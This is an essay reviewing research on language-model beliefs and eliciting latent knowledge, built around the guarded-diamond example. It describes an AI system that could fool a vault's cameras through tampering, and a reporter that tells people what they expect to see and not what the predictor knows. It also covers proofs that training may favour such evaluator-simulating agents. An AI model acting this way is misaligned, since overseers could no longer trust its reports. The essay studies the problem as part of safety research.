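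Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations with the part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning. The comparison comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache note several close similarities to the human workspace. The question about belief doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious, because Stich's requirement that beliefs combine in inference can be tested separately.

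The lens has limits as a test of belief. It finds directions through their effects on words, so some connection with verbal report is built into the method. It also works best for concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it might miss some flexible representations.

### What could a dog detector pass?

The dog unit in an image classifier can meet two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for its narrow subject. It can be accurate about which pictures contain dogs, and the network can use it to choose a label. Coherence barely applies to it. If the classifier converts its outputs into probabilities, they add up to 1, but only because the formula divides each value by the total. The classifier has no way to evaluate "This is a dog and Paris is in France", and its dog direction can't be used to judge anything except dogs.

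It also fails Evans's test, even if the network has detectors for other properties. In Filan's interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase describes how Google researchers looked for a direction that measures how striped a picture is. Suppose a network has detectors for dogs and stripes, each with one activation for the left half of a picture and one for the right. A dog in a striped coat on the left gives (4, 0) for both detectors. A plain dog on the left and a striped cushion on the right give (4, 0) for dogs and (0, 4) for stripes. Averaging over the picture, as InceptionV1 does near its output, gives 2 for each detector in both cases, so the label layer gets the same input from them whether or not the dog is striped. The network might have another unit for striped dogs, but Evans's constraint was meant to rule out having a special unit for every combination.

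In a model that combines pictures and text, the detector's signal could contribute to something much closer to a belief. The model might recognize a dog, retrieve the fact that dogs have two eyes, and conclude that a dog in profile has another eye on the far side of its head. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens shows that a model has recognized a face in an image, so visual information can reach representations that are available for report. But models answer questions about pictured entities less accurately than questions about named ones, which shows that recognition often fails to retrieve facts that the model has.

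Researchers could test the connection by replacing the model's internal signal for "dog" with its signal for "fish" while it processes a photograph of a dog. If the model then answered questions about the animal's breathing, skin and habitat as if it were a fish, its recognition of the dog would contribute to many inferences. If only the label changed, the signal would be hardly more flexible than it was in the classifier.

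If a model believes that a picture shows a dog, the belief belongs to the model as a whole, and the dog detector is one of the things that produced it. Similarly, a stored association, such as a key that responds to "the capital of Azerbaijan" paired with a value that favors "Baku", is not a belief by itself. It can help the model have a standing belief about Azerbaijan if other parts of the model can use the answer, whereas the dog detector normally contributes only a judgment about the present picture.

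A photograph of a dog with a third eye painted on its forehead could separate what a model has stored about dogs from what it perceives in the image. If the model believes that dogs have two eyes and can also see what the photograph shows, it should answer that dogs generally have two eyes and that this one appears to have three.

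## What kind of knowledge does eliciting latent knowledge require?

Researchers can test what a model believes about the capital of Azerbaijan because they already know the answer. It would often be more useful to learn what a model knows about things nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization. They ask how to train a model to report its latent knowledge, including knowledge of things its trainers cannot observe.

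### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. The devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The main part of the system is a predictor, which uses the camera's recent images to predict what the camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video the model rates highly.

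The search may find actions that keep the diamond safe, but it may also find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old recording, because the resulting videos look just as good. More cameras would help, although a powerful enough search might find a way to fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues would prefer to get the answer from the predictor, so they add a reporter that reads its internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label the answers only when they can tell what happened, so the reporter has to learn from easy cases and then answer hard ones.

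Training on the same labels could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer about the vault. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
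|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber takes the diamond and clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | an obvious photograph | no | no |
| A robber takes the diamond and flawlessly replaces the video signal | the diamond | no | yes |

The reporters give different answers only about the replaced signal, and people cannot label that case correctly. Both have the same loss on all the labeled cases, so training on those labels does not favor the translator. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 videos, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while an accurate translator matches only 990.

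Christiano and colleagues considered collecting better labels. For example, a person could operate the vault, exploit a software flaw that observers would overlook, and then label the video correctly. This would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer careful enough to check for every flaw a person could think of. The second reporter would fail only when the system used a flaw that no person understands, and nobody could label those cases.

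They also considered penalizing complicated reporters, since a translator doesn't need to contain a model of human reasoning. However, translation becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not. The Alignment Research Center later ran a competition and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, including those that won prizes. A counterexample here is a conceivable predictor for which a method would fail, so the method might still work on the predictors people actually build.

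### Can feedback guarantee honesty?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make part of the argument precise. Let *Y* be the fact in question, such as whether the diamond is there. An answer *y* is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if *y* is the most probable value according to the agent's own model A, given what the agent observes:

honest answer = the *y* that maximizes P_A(Y = y | the agent's observations)

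An evaluator who rewards answers has a different model and different observations, so the highest reward goes to

rewarded answer = the *y* that maximizes P_E(Y = y | the evaluator's observations)

Suppose the two answers agree throughout training but would differ in some other situation. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator, even if all the training feedback was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator.

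When feedback is correct, the theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not that training will usually fail. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that training doesn't favor any network over others that score equally well. Real training methods do favor some, but nobody knows whether they would favor the translator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling the model how good the oversight is, and then asking for the behavior that an ideal evaluator would reward. No ideal evaluator is available to provide examples, so the model would have to extrapolate, and it might arrive at either the truth or the opinion of a very careful person.

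### What would the predictor have to know?

Christiano and colleagues find it intuitive that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show. The argument is good but limited. If a theft normally leads to a picture of an empty pedestal, but a theft with a replaced signal leads to a picture of a diamond, the predictor has to distinguish the two cases somehow.

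The predictor may not have to work out what happens to the diamond. Suppose one cable carries the signal from the lens and another carries a recording. Once the predictor determines that the recording will reach the screen, it can predict a picture of a diamond without computing what is on the pedestal. Its activations then have mutual information with the tampering, but the predictor may have no answer to the owner's question. If so, an honest reporter would have to say that the predictor doesn't know.

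Christiano and colleagues count a bad answer as a failure to report knowledge when the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. *ELK Thought Dump* points out that they do not define "knows" precisely. It considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, under which someone knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true.

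*ELK Thought Dump* suggests replacing these "would" conditions with conditional probabilities. Suppose the predictor has correctly worked out that a row of dominoes will fall. If someone reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so on one reading of Nozick's definition it never knew that the domino would fall. It is more useful to ask how often the predictor's state and the event go together. For the vault, that means two requirements:

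P(state indicates tampering | tampering) ≈ 1
P(state indicates tampering | no tampering) ≈ 0

These are sensible conditions for trusting an answer, but a predictor could meet them in several ways. How it meets them determines whether finding a unit would help.

Eliciting latent knowledge is easiest if the network has a tampering detector, a direction whose activation rises whenever the predicted future includes tampering. The owner can then read that activation. But the owner still has to pick the right direction, and one that detects only tampering people would notice fits the labels equally well. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a person's mistaken beliefs about the vault can also be consistent. Researchers could test the direction on new kinds of tampering that they had secretly arranged, and change its activation to see whether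 the predicted images change as they should. Success would be good evidence that the direction detects tampering, but it wouldn't guarantee that the direction detects kinds no one has thought of.

The predictor might instead have stored a general rule, for example that a camera with altered software can show a recording. The rule is stored in the weights and is true whether or not there has been a robbery. The owner could therefore find where the network stores it without learning whether the diamond is there today, just as someone could find the neurons for Azerbaijan's capital without learning which country a new sentence is about. The owner could still learn the rule and check the camera's software. To provide the answer itself, the predictor has to detect that the software has changed and apply the rule. If the conclusion then has its own direction, a reporter can read it as it would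 read a detector, but if the predictor never draws the conclusion, the reporter has to draw it.

The hard case is a world model with no part that matches "diamond" or "tampering". Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that represents what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag. If the predictor tracked every atom separately, a reporter could count the carbon atoms above the pedestal. This would give the right answer in every training case if the pedestal always held either the whole diamond or nothing, but a lump of graphite, which is also carbon, would pass the same test. The correct rule has to consider how the atoms are arranged relative to one another, so the answer depends on a huge number of activations together and isn't contained in any single unit or direction.

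Even this case is fairly easy, because people know what diamonds are made of. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, in which the predictor uses no abstractions that a person would recognize. *ELK prize results* adds that a predictor might keep a list of claims in an internal language, storing each claim wherever there was room. It could then represent the tampering explicitly but in a different place each time. Friedl and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming that the people and the agent use the same variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

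### An interpretation for any set of answers

We might try to exclude the human simulator by requiring the reporter to translate. It would have to match words such as "diamond" and "pedestal" to parts of the predictor, and answer yes only if the sentence is true under that matching. This might not be enough. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to each of its terms, and Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation. A large predictor has so many parts that a reporter could probably find a matching that makes all the labels true, even if it matches "diamond" to something about the air conditioning.

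Even in a tiny example, many interpretations of a predictor's state can fit the training labels. Suppose the state consists of three yes-or-no values, which allows 2³ = 8 states. An interpretation of "the diamond is there" assigns yes or no to each state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 interpretations. Labels for four videos with different states fix four of the eight assignments, leaving 2⁴ = 16 interpretations that fit the labels perfectly. For any state absent from training, eight of these assign yes and eight assign no.

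More labels would settle the choice of interpretation in this example, and a preference for simple interpretations would narrow it in larger ones. But a reporter could learn a general method of working out what a person would answer and then constructing an interpretation that makes that answer true. This method would fit any number of human labels. The reporter would technically be translating, but it would give the same answers as the human simulator.

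So agreement with the labels cannot establish what a part of the predictor represents. How the predictor uses that part is further evidence. If an activation represents the diamond's presence on the pedestal, removing it should change the predicted reading of a scale under the pedestal, while removing an activation for the air conditioning would not. *ELK Thought Dump* considers a similar requirement, that the reporter be able to alter the predictor so that it reasons as if the answer were different. A bad reporter could meet this requirement by recording the alteration in a fixed part of the predictor and then simulating a person who believes the record. However, it would consult the same place for every question, which researchers might notice.

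Another idea is to have people study the predictor's parts directly, starting early in its training when it is still simple, and to train the reporter on their findings. The reporter would then have to rely on how the predictor works, but it would also reproduce these people's mistakes.

### Everything a Go program knows

A few months before the diamond example appeared, Filan (2021), in *Challenge*, asked readers to know everything the best Go program knows about the game. The best public program at the time was KataGo. Anyone who succeeded should be able to predict how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without running it, and to write a new program that plays the same way without copying the original's numbers. Filan chose Go partly because understanding a program's plans takes more than finding visual detectors, and partly because the task would force people to work out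 what it means for a model to know something.

The comments on *Challenge* are largely about the word "know". One reader suggested that much of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board that predicts who will win. There may be no shorter way to express the sum, and nobody could keep it in mind. Another reader thought it a category error to say that a network knows anything, since a game it learned from may leave no trace except a slightly different weight. Charlie Steiner argued that "know" has different implications for programs and people. Even if both can know things, it doesn't follow that a person can know what the program knows.

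Filan had propositional knowledge in mind, but was willing to count propositions such as "this move is good in that situation". This makes the challenge easier to understand, but it is just as large, because an athlete's instincts would also amount to an enormous list of such propositions.

Christiano suggested a "lazy" version of the goal, in which a system answers any question about what the program knows. Chess endgame tables, which list the outcome of every position with only a few pieces, work this way. Anyone can look up whether a certain position is a win for White, even though nobody can learn a whole table. Similarly, a Go player can get the program's evaluation of one position without understanding the sum of 20,000 features behind it. The player then recognizes this position as winning but has no general principle about Go.

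The lazy version would be enough for the owner of the diamond, who needs one correct answer and not a theory of tampering. But the owner lacks the checks available to Go players, who can run a Go program to catch a system that misreports its verdicts, and can often test the verdicts by playing on.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

People can sometimes acquire a program's knowledge without being able to state it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of its representations still correspond to human chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not have.

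They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", meaning information that helps with a task and includes nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a direction *v* in AlphaZero's activations, and search for the *v* with the smallest value of

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

that meets a set of constraints, such as fitting a whole sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers. Keeping this sum small tends to set most of the weights to zero. Schut and colleagues then kept only directions that contained information absent from human games and that another AI system could learn to use from examples.

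Four grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%.

The four grandmasters solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before, out of 12 or 16 in each round. Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but all four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved from practice alone. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

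The grandmasters' comments make it more plausible that they learned something specific. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. The advance weakens Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later. One grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's move clever after studying it. This player solved none of four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept did not transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected the right move in a new puzzle for fear of losing material.

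The grandmasters learned the concept from examples rather than from a sentence that expressed it, much as a child learns to pick out dogs, and they gained something closer to a recognitional ability than to a fact. This is hopeful for cases in which a model's concepts have no human names, because researchers could find a direction and teach it without putting it into words. But the method selected concepts that a direction can capture and that another AI system could learn, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lacks these properties. The lessons also depended on good moves, which AlphaZero already outputs, whereas a predictor that outputs only videos provides no correct answers about the diamond.

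### Right answers that a model does not give

For ordinary facts, researchers can look up the answer and measure how much a model knows but doesn't express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

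The score can be external, such as the model's probability of generating an answer, or internal, such as the output of a linear probe on its activations. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores for six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

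| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

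In these cases the model can recognize the answer but not produce it, so someone else has to supply "Volvo Buses" before the probe can pick it out. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the models' own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the list by hand, accuracy reached 32.0%. This matters less for the diamond, because "yes" and "no" are easy to list.

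A probe might also predict correctness from clues unrelated to what this particular model knows, such as how obscure the question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using a model's own activations, and those of other models, to predict whether it would answer correctly. Overall, the model's own activations were no better. They were better on factual questions about which the models disagreed, but not on mathematics. This suggests that probes can detect something specific to a model's memory for facts, though an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show it.

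Hidden knowledge may also be less hidden than it seems. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It answered "YES" every time and was right exactly half the time. A linear probe ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. But a quantity much closer to the output did nearly as well, at 89%:

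margin = score of "YES" − score of "NO"

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the margins are 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions, and 4 and 3 for two invalid ones. All four answers will be "YES", although the margins rank both valid conclusions above both invalid ones. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5 corrects both mistakes. Villuri and colleagues fitted one such adjustment on other kinds of argument, and it raised the real model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked conclusions hardly better than the margin did.

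They use the comparison to tell apart three reasons for uninformative answers.

| Why the answers are uninformative | Probe | Margin | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is wrong | ranks well | ranks well | moving the threshold |
| The output misses what the model has computed | ranks well | near chance | reading the activations |
| The probe finds no answer to read | near chance | near chance | nothing that a linear probe can offer |

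Most of the hidden knowledge in Villuri and colleagues' logic task could be recovered by adjusting the threshold on the model's output. This doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues' result for facts, because a model has to recall a fact such as a bus's manufacturer from memory, whereas the premises in a logic task already determine whether a conclusion follows. But it is a reason to try simple corrections to the output before concluding that the knowledge is available only in the model's internal states. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text can predict correctness as well as probes do.

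Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model to have a secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses secrets such as a particular word or the user's gender, and first confirms that the models can use what they learned, for example by giving hints about the word. Researchers can then check methods for extracting the secret against a known answer. But people already have words for these secrets, so success would be weak evidence that the methods work on a predictor whose concepts match none of ours.

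A probe that finds nothing has the same limitation. Villuri and colleagues asked models where an ant would be after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54, when guessing would give 0.50, and they reasonably conclude that the model had not worked out the answer. A linear probe for "the diamond is there" might also score near chance on the predictor that tracks atoms, but possibly because the answer depends on how the atoms are arranged. The predictor might have everything needed to locate the diamond, and the probe alone could not distinguish it from one that had never computed the diamond's location.
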